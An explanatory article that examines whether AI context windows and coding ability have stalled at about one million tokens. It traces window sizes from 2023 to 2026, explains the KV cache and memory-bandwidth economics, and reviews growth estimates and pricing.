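# Have AI context windows and coding ability stalled at one million tokens?

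## What a context window is and what it would mean to stall

A context window is the largest amount of text that a language model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. OpenAI defines it as the maximum number of tokens in a single request. Google announced a window of one million tokens for its Gemini models in February 2024. In late 2026, most flagship models from the largest developers still have windows of about that size, and some observers conclude that progress in both window length and coding ability has stopped. Whether they are right depends on which of the two is being judged and what counts as stopping.

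### Tokens and what fills the window

A token can be a single character, a piece of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. The rule is loose because capital letters and even a leading space can change how software splits a word. Other languages have different ratios, and two models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

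That variation affects how much text a stated window holds. In Anthropic's *Models overview*, a guide to the company's Claude models, one million tokens come to about 750,000 words on Claude Opus 4.6 but only about 555,000 on Claude Opus 4.7, which has a new tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). Both models have a stated window of one million tokens, but Opus 4.7's holds about a quarter less English.

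Google's *Long context* equates one million tokens with eight average-length English novels, or with 50,000 lines of code at 80 characters a line. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window?* puts 200,000 tokens at about 500 pages, so a million would be about 2,500. Screenshots use up the space much faster. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates, in *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, that an agent recording its work as two screenshots a second would fill a million tokens in roughly half an hour.

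The window also has to hold far more than the user's question. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the count includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), all earlier messages, attached files and images, descriptions of the tools the model can call, and the results of those tools. It also includes the answer and any reasoning the model writes first. On every Claude model with a million-token window, reasoning from earlier turns stays in the count by default. The model handles each request independently, so the software has to resend the earlier conversation at every turn.

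Coding agents are programs in which a model reads files, edits them and runs tests in a loop. They fill a context window quickly because each turn adds files, tool output and earlier responses, as SemiAnalysis' *Long context* explains. A simulated session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window* opens with 4,200 tokens of instructions that the user never sees. If the agent then read three 500-line files, that would add 30,000 tokens at Google's ratio, which works out to 20 tokens a line, and a test log might add another 5,000. At that rate, a 200,000-token window would overflow in the sixth round of reading and testing, while a million-token window would last for 28 rounds.

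Anthropic's service rejects a request whose input exceeds the context window, and it cuts off an answer that reaches the limit.

The limit is partly a commercial choice. Anthropic has offered one of its Opus models with a million-token window on its own service but a 200,000-token window on Microsoft Foundry, a cloud platform. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind held back a ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of its cost. So if advertised windows stop growing, developers may be unable to build longer ones, or they may just not find them worth selling.

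### How earlier text reaches the next token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that produce text one token at a time and draw on the earlier text through an operation called attention. For each token, every layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label to match against it, and the value like the content the label describes.

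To produce the next token, the model compares the newest token's query q with the key kᵢ of each token so far, which gives a score sᵢ = q·kᵢ/√d, where d is the length of the lists. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), and averages all the values using those weights. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an agent is writing a call to a function whose definition is 40,000 tokens back, much of the weight should fall on that definition.

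The keys and values of old tokens do not change when new ones arrive, so the software keeps them in memory, in the key-value (KV) cache. Recomputing them at every step would take an amount of work that grows with the square of the text's length, according to *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026). The cache avoids this work, but Singh (2026) explains in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that it grows in proportion to the text and that the model reads all of it again for each new token, so doubling the context doubles both the storage and the reading per token.

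### Three claims in one question

People who ask whether AI has stalled at one million tokens may mean that windows have stopped growing, that models use long inputs no better than before, or that coding ability has levelled off. Any one of these could be true while the other two are false. Take an invented model A, and three models that might succeed it a year later:

| Model | Window (tokens) | Longest input on which 80% of answers are right (tokens) | Programming tasks solved, out of 100 |
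|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 50 |
| B | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 70 |
| C | 4,000,000 | 200,000 | 70 |
| D | 4,000,000 | 600,000 | 50 |

If the successor is B, only the window has stalled. If it is C, the model accepts four times as many tokens, but its answers about long documents start to go wrong at the same length as before. The 20 extra programming tasks it solves fit easily within 200,000 tokens. D accepts longer inputs and answers questions about them more accurately, but it solves no more tasks than A because the 50 it fails are short and hard.

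The independence has limits, because a model cannot use text that it cannot accept. The developer of B could raise the figure of 600,000 to one million, but no further without a longer window. Coding ability could be limited in the same way if a task required two million tokens at once. Many long tasks do not, since each step depends only on the result of the previous one. Others depend on details from throughout the task, and nobody can say in advance which details will matter.

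### What "stalled" can mean

In the strict sense, a series has stalled when its best value is no higher at the end of a stated period than at the start, and the period is clearly longer than the usual wait between advances. If it is still growing, but below its earlier trend, it has slowed down. Growth may sometimes continue even though the measure can no longer detect it.

To apply the strict definition, we have to choose which series to measure. For windows there are two obvious candidates. The record window is the longest that any model offers at a given date, and the flagship window is that of a leading developer's strongest generally available model. The two can differ. Meta claims ten million tokens for its Llama 4 Scout, as *The million token models* notes, so the record has passed one million tokens while most flagships remain there.

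The period matters just as much, and here some arithmetic helps. Analysts usually plot series of this kind on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so that the step from 100 to 400 is as tall as the step from 400 to 1,600. Steady multiplication then makes a straight line. If a series goes from x to y in t years, its yearly growth factor is (y/x)^(1/t), and its doubling time in years is t × log 2 / log(y/x). Here is an invented series that quadruples once a year and then stops:

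| Month | Record | Height on a log scale (base 10) | Yearly growth factor since month 0 | Doubling time since month 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.0 | – | – |
| 12 | 400 | 2.6 | 4 | 6 months |
| 24 | 1,600 | 3.2 | 4 | 6 months |
| 36 | 1,600 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| 48 | 1,600 | 3.2 | 2 | 12 months |

In month 23 the record is still 400. It has not moved for eleven months, but the series has not stalled, because the next step is due in a month and arrives on time. A look at the record between two steps can therefore suggest a stall where there is none. By month 48, two expected steps have failed to arrive and the record is a sixteenth of what it would have been on the old trend, so the series has stalled by the strict definition. Yet the average since month 0 still shows a doubling every twelve months, because an average taken from far enough back can hide a stall. The wait between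 steps can be long in practice too. In Epoch AI's data, the record window did not grow for more than ten months before it jumped in April 2025.

A slowdown is a weaker finding than a stall, because growth continues. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5 times a year, which still doubles it every nine months.

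Whether growth counts as slow also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI found that the longest windows grew about thirtyfold a year from mid-2023, doubling every two and a half months. According to figures Rickard collected in *The Context Length Observation*, the windows of OpenAI's earlier models grew from 512 tokens in 2018 to 4,096 in 2022, a factor of about 1.7 a year. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, complained in a March 2026 issue, *Context Drought*, that windows had grown by just under a factor of ten in two years. That is about threefold a year, much slower than the growth Epoch AI found but faster than that of OpenAI's earlier models.

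The same issue quotes one of the newsletter's hosts saying that windows have been "effectively stuck at a million for two years". A single measure cannot have both grown almost tenfold and been stuck. Perhaps the first remark is about the record window and the second is about the windows most customers can buy, but those claims need different evidence.

The third possibility is that a measure can no longer show growth. This is unlikely for stated context windows, because a token count has no upper limit, but tests of coding and long-input use have a maximum score. Suppose a coding test has 100 problems, and five are so faulty that no correct solution passes. A model that solves the other 95 will get the same score as a much stronger model.

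*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically too close to tell apart and are near the ceiling. It calls the result stagnation when the scores cluster well below the ceiling, which may come from a limit in the models, noise or a defect in the test. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it examined were saturated, and older ones were saturated more often. Both terms describe how rival models compare at one date. Five developers could have equal scores while all of them are improving, so showing that ability has stalled also requires scores from earlier dates, on a test where scores can still rise.

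### The competing views

Much of the disagreement is about the causes of a stall and whether window length matters at all. Latent Space attributes the stall to the cost of memory, citing a global shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip. It offered to bet that windows would not go meaningfully above one million tokens in the next two years. Others expect more efficient forms of attention to restart the growth, and *The Memory Problem* cites NVIDIA research in which response time stays constant however long the context is. *The million token models* argues that how well a model uses its window now matters more than how large the window is. Many builders of agents work around the limit, for instance with compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary so that work can continue. Sceptics about coding say the reported gains are overstated, because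 benchmark scores have risen faster than the models' usefulness in real software work.

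## How context windows grew from 2023 to 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the standard version had a context window of 8,000 tokens and a second version had one of 32,000. In April 2025 Meta claimed ten million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, about 300 times the larger GPT-4 window, and no developer appears to have sold a model with a longer window since. The windows of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's flagship models grew less steadily, with long periods without change, large jumps and a few reductions. By late 2026 all three companies' flagships had windows of about one million tokens.

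Each row of the table shows the record context window and the windows of the three flagships after the change in the second column (k means thousand, M means million). Where a developer sold a model with several window sizes, the table lists the largest. The flagship columns show the window size available to ordinary customers, unless marked as a preview or a beta.

| Date | Change | Record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
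|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 (8k and 32k) | 32k | 32k | – | – |
| Jul 2023 | Claude 2 (earlier Claude models had 100k from May) | 100k | 32k | 100k | 8k |
| Nov 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200k | 32k | 200k | 8k |
| Feb 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro announced | 1M (preview) | 32k | 200k | 128k; 1M in preview |
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1M (preview) | 128k | 200k | 128k; 1M in preview |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro extended | 2M | 128k | 200k | 2M (waitlist at first) |
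| Dec 2024 | o1 | 2M | 200k | 200k | 2M |
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2M | 200k | 200k | 1M |
| Apr 2025 | Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 10M | 200k | 200k | 1M |
| Apr 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 10M | 1M | 200k | 1M |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 10M | 400k | 200k | 1M |
| Aug 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 extended | 10M | 400k | 200k; 1M in beta | 1M |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4; Claude Opus 4.6 at 1M for all | 10M | 1M | 1M | 1M |
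| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 10M | 1.05M | 1M | 1M |
| Oct 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 10M | 1.05M | 1M | 1.05M |
| Nov 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon | 10M | 1.05M | 1M | 1.05M |

Most figures up to June 2025 come from Epoch AI, which collected them from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and gives them in round numbers. The developers' own documents are more exact. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* states a window of 1,048,576 tokens (1,024 times 1,024), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states 1,050,000. Both are at most five per cent above one million.

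The Anthropic column ends with the Opus models. Claude Fable 5.2 became available on Google Cloud on 9 November 2026, but its entry in the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (Google Cloud, 2026) gives no window size.

### No step from 256,000 to a million

No leading flagship model had a 256,000-token context window as an intermediate step to a million. OpenAI and Anthropic each went from 200,000 tokens to a million, and Google went from 128,000 to a million or more within a few months.

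Codestral, a coding model that the French company Mistral released in January 2025, is the only one of the 123 models in Epoch AI's data with a window near 256,000 tokens. Windows of this size are easier to find among small models that people can run themselves. Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* lists a window of 262,144 tokens (256 times 1,024) for Google's open model Gemma 4, from April 2026. OmniCoder-9B, a small coding model that Latent Space covered in March 2026, has a window of the same size, which its developers say users can extend beyond a million. People who mostly work with such models may well have seen windows grow from 256,000 to a million, but frontier models did not grow that way.

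The largest context window passed one million tokens long before most flagship models came near that size. *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, a series of dated notes by the software developer Simon Willison, describes Google's February 2024 announcement of 128,000 tokens for general release, a million in a limited preview, and ten million in research. In May, TechTarget's *What Google Gemini AI updates mean for software developers* gave June as the expected date for general availability of the million-token version, and Google was opening a waitlist for two million. OpenAI first offered a million tokens fourteen months after Google's announcement. Anthropic took eighteen months to reach a public beta and twenty-five to reach general availability.

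Anthropic's delay had little to do with what its models could accept. When it launched the Claude 3 family in March 2024 with 200,000-token windows, it said all three models could accept more than a million tokens and that it might offer this to selected customers, as Willison notes. The million-token beta for Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025 was open only to customers who had bought at least $400 of credit or had negotiated their own limits. On 13 March 2026 Anthropic made the million-token window generally available on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. For those two years the table's Anthropic column shows what the company chose to sell, and any other flat stretch in the table may also reflect what a company chose to sell rather than what its models could accept.

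Some flagship models had smaller context windows than their predecessors. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives an input limit of two million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro and one million for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came between them, had a limit of two million, but Google released it only as an experimental model, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Google has not returned to two million in any Gemini 4 model.

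Whether OpenAI retreated is more debatable. GPT-4.1 had a context window of a million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5 had 400,000 in August. The next versions kept the smaller size for a while. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* lists 400,000 for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI positioned as its flagship for development teams. But GPT-4.1 was arguably never the flagship. At launch OpenAI offered it only to developers, and two days later it released o3, a reasoning model with 200,000 tokens. If o3 counts as the flagship of that spring, the context windows of OpenAI's flagships grew from 200,000 to 400,000 to one million tokens without ever shrinking. Either way, OpenAI had already shown that it could serve a million tokens when it launched GPT-5 with fewer than half as many.

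Meta made the largest reduction. It holds the record for context window size, at ten million tokens, but now offers Muse Wonder, Muse Ember and Muse Spark 1.3 through Google Cloud with one million each.

This history also explains the two remarks in Latent Space's March 2026 issue, that context windows had grown just under tenfold in two years and that they had been stuck at a million tokens for two years. Between early 2024 and March 2026, the record rose by a factor of 9.5, from Google's 1,048,576 tokens to Meta's ten million. The second remark fits Google's flagship, which offered a million tokens at both ends of the period, at least to customers in the preview, but it does not fit the other developers. The window of Anthropic's flagship grew fivefold in those two years, and that of OpenAI's grew at least eightfold.

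### The models of autumn 2026

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek all released models with context windows of about a million tokens in the autumn of 2026. Besides Astra, LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* lists the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at 1.05 million each. OpenAI says a later model, GPT-6.1 Sol, comes close to Astra's performance at a lower cost.

Google made four Gemini 4 models generally available in five weeks: Argon on 13 October, Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet, With Swarm Tool* reports that Google calls Carbon its "strongest model" yet. Hydrogen is meant for fast everyday work. The four models differ in price, speed and purpose, but Google Cloud gives them all the same limit of 1,048,576 tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash,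 which arrived on the same platform in October, also takes up to a million tokens.

A one-million-token context window therefore no longer distinguishes a developer's best model from its cheaper ones. It was a selling point of Gemini in 2024, but by late 2026 it looks more like a standard size.

OpenAI's newest flagship, Astra, accepts less input than GPT-4.1, a model seventeen months older, which even suggests a slight decline. According to OpenAI, Astra's window of 1,050,000 tokens consists of at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. GPT-4.1 had a stated limit of 1,047,576 tokens and could write up to 32,768. Even if its stated limit had to cover the output too, GPT-4.1 could take about 1,015,000 tokens of input, ten per cent more than Astra.

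### Epoch AI's thirtyfold trend

Epoch AI's estimate of context window growth, thirtyfold a year (90% confidence interval 10 to 50), is the best known and the highest. Epoch AI selected models whose windows were among the ten longest when they were released, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window size against release date. The line accounts for about three quarters of the variation (R² = 0.76). The data run from May 2023 to 5 June 2025.

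This trend tracks the ten longest windows, and it probably rises more steeply than the record itself because of how models are selected. The dataset is so small at the start that the first ten models all qualify. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2-70B each count as having one of the longest windows of mid-2023 with 4,000 tokens, although Claude 2 had 100,000 by July. By late February 2025, ten models already had a million tokens or more, so new models with a million no longer qualified, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. The only model released after February 2025 that qualifies is Llama 4 Scout, with ten million. The trend line is steeper because the small early windows lower its start and Llama 4 Scout raises its end.

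The record context window alone gives a lower growth rate. It rose from 100,000 tokens in July 2023 to ten million in April 2025, a 100-fold increase in 1.74 years, or about 14-fold a year. That rate is within Epoch AI's interval, but without Scout the record in April 2025 would have been two million tokens, and the growth rate would have been between five- and sixfold a year.

Carrying the trend forward shows how far the windows have fallen behind it. From April 2025 to December 2026 is 20 months, or 1.67 years. Starting at ten million tokens:

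- at 30 times a year, 10 million × 30^1.67 ≈ 2.9 billion tokens;
- at 10 times a year, the bottom of the interval, about 460 million;
- at 50 times a year, the top, about 6.8 billion.

The projected 2.9 billion tokens would hold about 23,000 novels at Google's rate of eight per million tokens. The longest window on offer is still ten million tokens, 1/290 of that. Newer models built around attention that needs less compute do not exceed it. SubQ Savant has a window of four million tokens, and Fern has one of ten million.

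The projection may start too high because Scout, with its ten million tokens, was an outlier. Starting instead from GPT-4.1's one million and using the slowest rate in the interval still gives 46 million tokens for December 2026. No flagship has even a twentieth of that. Epoch AI was describing past growth and did not predict that it would continue. The period of thirtyfold growth ended in spring 2025, so that figure is no longer the current rate.

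### Growth from two starting points

How much growth remains depends on the series and the starting date. The next table starts from July 2023, when Anthropic released Claude 2, and May 2024, when Google extended Gemini 1.5 Pro. The last two columns give each window's average annual growth factor up to December 2026.

| Series | July 2023 | May 2024 | Dec 2026 | Per year since July 2023 | Per year since May 2024 |
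|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 100k | 2M | 10M | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI flagship | 32k | 128k | 1.05M | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic flagship | 100k | 200k | 1M | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Google flagship | 8k | 2M | 1.05M | 4.2 | 0.8 |

All of these averages fall below Epoch AI's interval. Such calculations are sensitive to the starting date. Google's two figures use starting dates ten months apart, and one shows more than fourfold growth a year while the other shows a decline.

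The record window's average growth factor of 1.9 since May 2024 comes from a single jump eleven months into that period, rather than from slow, steady growth. The current record has lasted 20 months, while no earlier record in the table of window sizes lasted more than eleven. By the strict definition, the record window has stalled at ten million tokens, not one million.

Whether flagship context windows have stalled depends on the developer. Google's has stayed at one million tokens since March 2025, below its 2024 level, despite several new models. That looks like a stall. OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagships both reached one million tokens for ordinary customers in March 2026, nine months ago. Latent Space places OpenAI's general release one week before Anthropic's. Anthropic's previous increase took more than two years, so nine months without another proves little by itself.

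Growth across all three since 2024 has consisted of catching up. In May 2024 the largest flagship window was more than fifteen times the size of the smallest. In late 2026 the three are within five per cent of each other, and none is as large as Google's was in May 2024. Latent Space's bet that windows would not go meaningfully above a million tokens by March 2028 has held so far for flagships, though more than a year remains.

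### The limit on output

A model's output limit, the most it may write in answer to one request, has usually been far smaller than its context window, but Google's rose sharply in 2026. Gemini 1.0 Pro could write 2,048 tokens and Gemini 1.5 Pro 8,192, according to Willison. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the limit to 65,536, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) still listed 64,000 in July 2026. Google then raised it to one million with Argon, a change that Eastern Eye describes as a way to work through longer tasks in fewer separate steps. The stated limit grew by a factor of 512 from Gemini 1.0 Pro to Argon. OpenAI's has grown more modestly, from 32,768 tokens on GPT-4.1 to 128,000 on GPT-5.2, and it remains 128,000 on Astra.

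Google Cloud's release notes list several conditions on Google's million-token context window. The most important is that input and output share a total of 1,048,576 tokens. A codebase of 600,000 tokens leaves at most 448,576 for the output. An input of one million tokens leaves only 48,576, fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro's output limit of 65,536. Output also includes the model's reasoning and tool calls, so the final answer may be a small part of it.

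The output also normally arrives in segments. On Argon, each segment can have up to 65,536 tokens if the text streams to the user as the model writes it, or 32,768 if it arrives all at once. To go further, the user's software has to send back a continuation token, a marker the service uses to resume the unfinished output. Filling the whole limit would take at least 16 streamed segments or 32 non-streamed ones. Google's programming libraries can handle this automatically, or the developer can let the job run in the background on Google's servers.

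At Argon's general release on 13 October 2026, long outputs worked only in the beta version of one programming interface. Google extended them to a second interface on 5 November. Neon's output limit also depends on how it is used. NDTV Profit, citing Google's model card, reports 64,000 tokens for standard responses and up to a million through background processing.

Raising the output limit from 64,000 tokens to a million changes less for a coding agent than it might seem. An agent could already produce far more than 64,000 tokens over a session, because each turn had its own output limit and earlier turns stayed in the context window. Argon can now do in one turn what would have taken 16 full ones, which should help when interrupting a long chain of reasoning would make it worse. The context window is the same size as before.

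## The case that windows have stalled because memory is scarce

Google sold a two-million-token window in 2024 and later went back to one million, so the technology allowed more than the largest developers now offer. One explanation is that every token of context takes up fast memory, which has become scarce and expensive. Some people who hold this view blame a shortage of memory chips, which new factories would end. Others blame a lasting imbalance in AI chips, which can calculate much faster than they can read from memory.

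### The bet and the forecast

On the day Anthropic made its million-token window generally available, Latent Space offered a bet that windows would not go "meaningfully" above one million tokens by March 2028. It argued that data centres had too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to hold longer contexts, and were short even of ordinary DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones.

In a podcast conversation reprinted in the same issue, the newsletter's host, who writes as swyx, goes further and tells the semiconductor analyst Doug O'Laughlin that a million tokens will be the limit for five or ten years, and that even doubling it is physically impossible. O'Laughlin partly agrees, but he thinks more supply will probably appear eventually. Until then, he expects prices to ration context. Free users might get a window of 1,000 tokens, while a million-token window would be "like a mansion"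 and cost a hundred times as much.

Google's two-million-token window already disproves the claim about doubling. The bet is easier to defend, but it doesn't specify a developer or define "meaningfully". Llama 4 Scout already had a claimed window of ten million tokens, so the bet makes sense only for flagship models.

The opposing forecast is hard to confirm. Latent Space recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying at a town hall in January 2026 that windows would become 100 times longer. A long summary of the event, Stellar Moments' *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026), contains no forecast about windows. It instead records Altman's prediction that intelligence at the level of GPT-5.2 would cost "at least 100x less" by the end of 2027.

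Still, swyx attended and asked Altman a question. According to Latent Space's *Sam Altman's AI Combinator* (2026), Altman was also talking to the audience before the recording began. He may have made the forecast then, or Latent Space may have misremembered his forecast about cost. A hundredfold increase would have taken GPT-5.2's window from 400,000 tokens to 40 million, or a one-million-token window to 100 million.

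Altman's better-documented remarks are about memory in a broader sense. BusinessGhana's *Sam Altman's goal for ChatGPT to remember your whole life* quotes him at a 2025 event describing his ideal as a "very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context", with no date attached in that passage. In December, The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* (2025) reported that he expected the next breakthrough to be "infinite, perfect memory" and that OpenAI was working towards it in 2026. Neither remark is a forecast about context windows, because a product could provide that kind of memory by searching stored records.

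### How much memory a token takes

Most of the memory cost of a long context comes from the KV cache. Each layer of a model runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and several heads can share one stored set of keys and values, called a KV head. The cache then takes up:

bytes per token = layers × 2 × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and the head dimension is the length of each list. Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose dimensions are public, has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, and stores each number in two bytes. Each token therefore needs 80 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kB. A million tokens would need about 328 GB.

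According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia rack of 72 AI chips, has 13.4 TB of high-bandwidth memory. Llama's weights, the numbers it learned in training, take up 140 GB of that, which leaves room for 40 conversations of a million tokens each.

Smaller models need a lot of memory too. The Chinese company Alibaba released two open models with million-token windows in January 2025. According to Alibaba's requirements, quoted by Willison, the version with 14 billion parameters needs at least 320 GB to use the full window. That is the capacity of four Nvidia H100 chips, although the model's weights would take up only about 28 GB at two bytes each.

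Since the rack reads the whole cache for every token it writes, its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read, matters too. Epoch AI gives this as 576 TB a second. At that rate it can go through its full memory about 43 times a second. For Llama 3 70B, that gives these upper limits:

| Context per conversation (tokens) | Cache per conversation | Conversations that fit in the rack | Tokens written per second by the whole rack |
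|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.6 GB | about 5,000 | about 217,000 |
| 128,000 | 42 GB | 316 | about 13,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 328 GB | 40 | about 1,700 |
| 10,000,000 | 3.3 TB | 4 | about 170 |

Real systems are slower. When Epoch AI fitted its own model of serving costs to 111 test runs, it found an effective bandwidth of about 30% of the stated figure. The proportions in the table would stay the same. Each user gets about 43 tokens a second at any of the lengths shown, but a rack full of million-token conversations serves less than a hundredth as many users as one full of short conversations.

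### Why bandwidth runs out first

Reiner Pope runs the chip start-up MatX, in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has invested, and used to work on Google's AI chips. He explained the economics of long contexts to Patel in an April 2026 episode, *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*. Pope's argument is about the balance inside the chip and would hold even if memory were plentiful.

Suppose a group of chips serves B conversations together and writes one new token for each. Pope estimates two times:

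- computing time = B × N / F
- memory time = (W + B × L × b) / M

N is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses for any one token, and F is the number of multiplications the chips can do per second. W is the size of all the weights in bytes, L is the length of each context in tokens, b is the cache size per token in bytes, and M is the memory bandwidth. Since the chips can calculate and read at the same time, the step takes at least as long as the calculation or the reading, whichever is longer.

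All the conversations use the same weights, so each read of the weights can serve thousands of users. But each conversation has its own cache, which takes L × b / M to read no matter how many other conversations there are. Computing time does not depend on the context length L. As contexts get longer, memory time therefore eventually exceeds computing time, and after that, doubling the context doubles the cost of each new token.

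Memory capacity is easier to work around than bandwidth. If a user goes to lunch mid-conversation, the provider can move the cache from HBM to ordinary memory, flash storage or even a hard disk, and bring it back later. Pope suspects that providers offer to keep a cache for either five minutes or an hour because different kinds of storage suit different waiting times. But moving the cache doesn't reduce the bandwidth needed once the model starts writing again.

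#### The quadratic term

For each new token, attention's computation and the amount of cache it reads both grow in proportion to the length of the context, so a longer context does not change the ratio between them. Explanations of long context often cite computation that grows with the square of the text's length, which is the total for the whole text.

More than 95% of a GB200 rack's computing power is idle while it reads a long cache for Llama 3 70B. In that model, eight attention heads share each stored key and value, so each byte of cache requires eight arithmetic operations. In the time it takes to read one byte, the rack can do roughly 300 operations in the 16-bit arithmetic that matches Llama's cache, or 1,250 in four-bit arithmetic.

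Computation does become the limit when a model first processes a long input. The model handles many tokens in parallel, so one read from memory serves all of them, and attention has to compare half a trillion pairs in an input of a million tokens. Pope leaves attention out of his calculation of computing time because he expects its effect to show only at millions of tokens. That suits a model whose attention takes much less computation than Llama 3 70B's. In Llama 3 70B, attention takes as much computation as the weights at about 53,000 tokens, and about nine times as much over an input of a million tokens.

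Epoch AI's calculations support part of Pope's argument. Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model that compresses its cache, and found that bandwidth limits the writing stage. But for whole requests, including reading the input, it found that the computation needed grows faster than the bandwidth needed as inputs get longer. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, a rack could serve about 870 users before computation became the limit, but with 25,000 tokens it could serve only about 130. Yet the same article describes long coding requests as more deeply limited by memory. Which limit applies probably depends on how much of the input is new. When a coding agent resends a history that the provider has cached, the model needs little new computation, but it still has to read the whole cache for each token it writes.

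### Pope's inference from Gemini's prices

Pope then uses a public price to estimate how large Gemini's cache is. Patel had pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro costs 50% more once a request goes over 200,000 tokens. Pope supposes that Google put the step near the length at which memory time overtakes computing time. Setting the two equal, and ignoring the weights because many users share them, gives:

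b = N / (F/M) / L = 100 billion / 300 / 200,000 ≈ 1,667 bytes per token

He calls the result plausible but perhaps a little small. With 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and one byte per number, the keys and values for one layer take 2,048 bytes per token, and some models share one long-range cache among all their layers. Llama 3 70B needs 160 times as much because it keeps a separate cache for each of its 80 layers and uses two bytes per number.

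Several of the inputs are guesses. Google has not published Gemini's number of active parameters, so Pope guesses 100 billion. The result changes in proportion to that number, so 50 billion would give about 830 bytes and 300 billion would give 5,000. He also assumes that the model attends to its whole context, and that Google prices close to cost because a competitor could otherwise undercut it.

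Pope's figure of 300 is the number of four-bit multiplications a chip can do in the time it takes to read one four-bit number. Epoch AI's specifications for the GB200 rack give a similar 312. But a byte holds two four-bit numbers, so the ratio per byte is about 600, which would halve his estimate from 1,667 bytes to roughly 830. His estimate would be right for eight-bit arithmetic, which the chips do at half the speed.

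An error of a factor of two would not change the comparison with other models much:

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 1 million tokens | Cache for 100 million tokens | Million-token caches that would fit in a GB200 rack's HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 328 kB | 328 GB | 33 TB | 40 |
| Kimi K2.6 (from Epoch AI's figures) | 35 kB | 35 GB | 3.5 TB | about 380 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Pope's estimate) | 1.7 kB | 1.7 GB | 167 GB | about 8,000 |

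If Pope is right about Gemini, memory capacity does not limit its window to a million tokens. A cache for 100 million tokens, the length Patel suggested for a month of an employee's work, would fit in the memory of a single GB200 chip, but the cost of reading it would be the obstacle. By Pope's equations, writing a token costs five times as much with a million tokens of context as with 200,000, and 500 times as much with 100 million.

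With Llama's cache, however, Altman's trillion tokens would fill about 24,000 GB200 racks for one person. Epoch AI says Nvidia had sold 27,000 of those racks by the end of 2025. With a cache as small as Pope's estimate, the tokens would still fill 124 racks, though Altman's "very tiny" model might need less.

### How well prices track costs

Pope also told Patel that windows had shot up from about 8,000 tokens to between 100,000 and 200,000 and had hovered there for the last year or two. He took this as evidence that anything much longer would cost too much. As a description of what was on sale, it was wrong. All three of the largest developers offered a million tokens by the time he spoke. His range fits the lengths at which surcharges began much better. Willison recorded these prices per million tokens:

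| Model | Surcharge begins at | Input price, below and above | Output price, below and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 128,000 tokens | $3.50 and $7 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 200,000 tokens | $1.25 and $2.50 | $10 and $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August 2025) | 200,000 tokens | $3 and $6 | $15 and $22.50 |

Anthropic dropped its surcharge for long prompts in March 2026, so a 900,000-token request cost the same per token as a 9,000-token one. Google still charged more above 200,000 tokens on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI above 272,000 on GPT-5.4.

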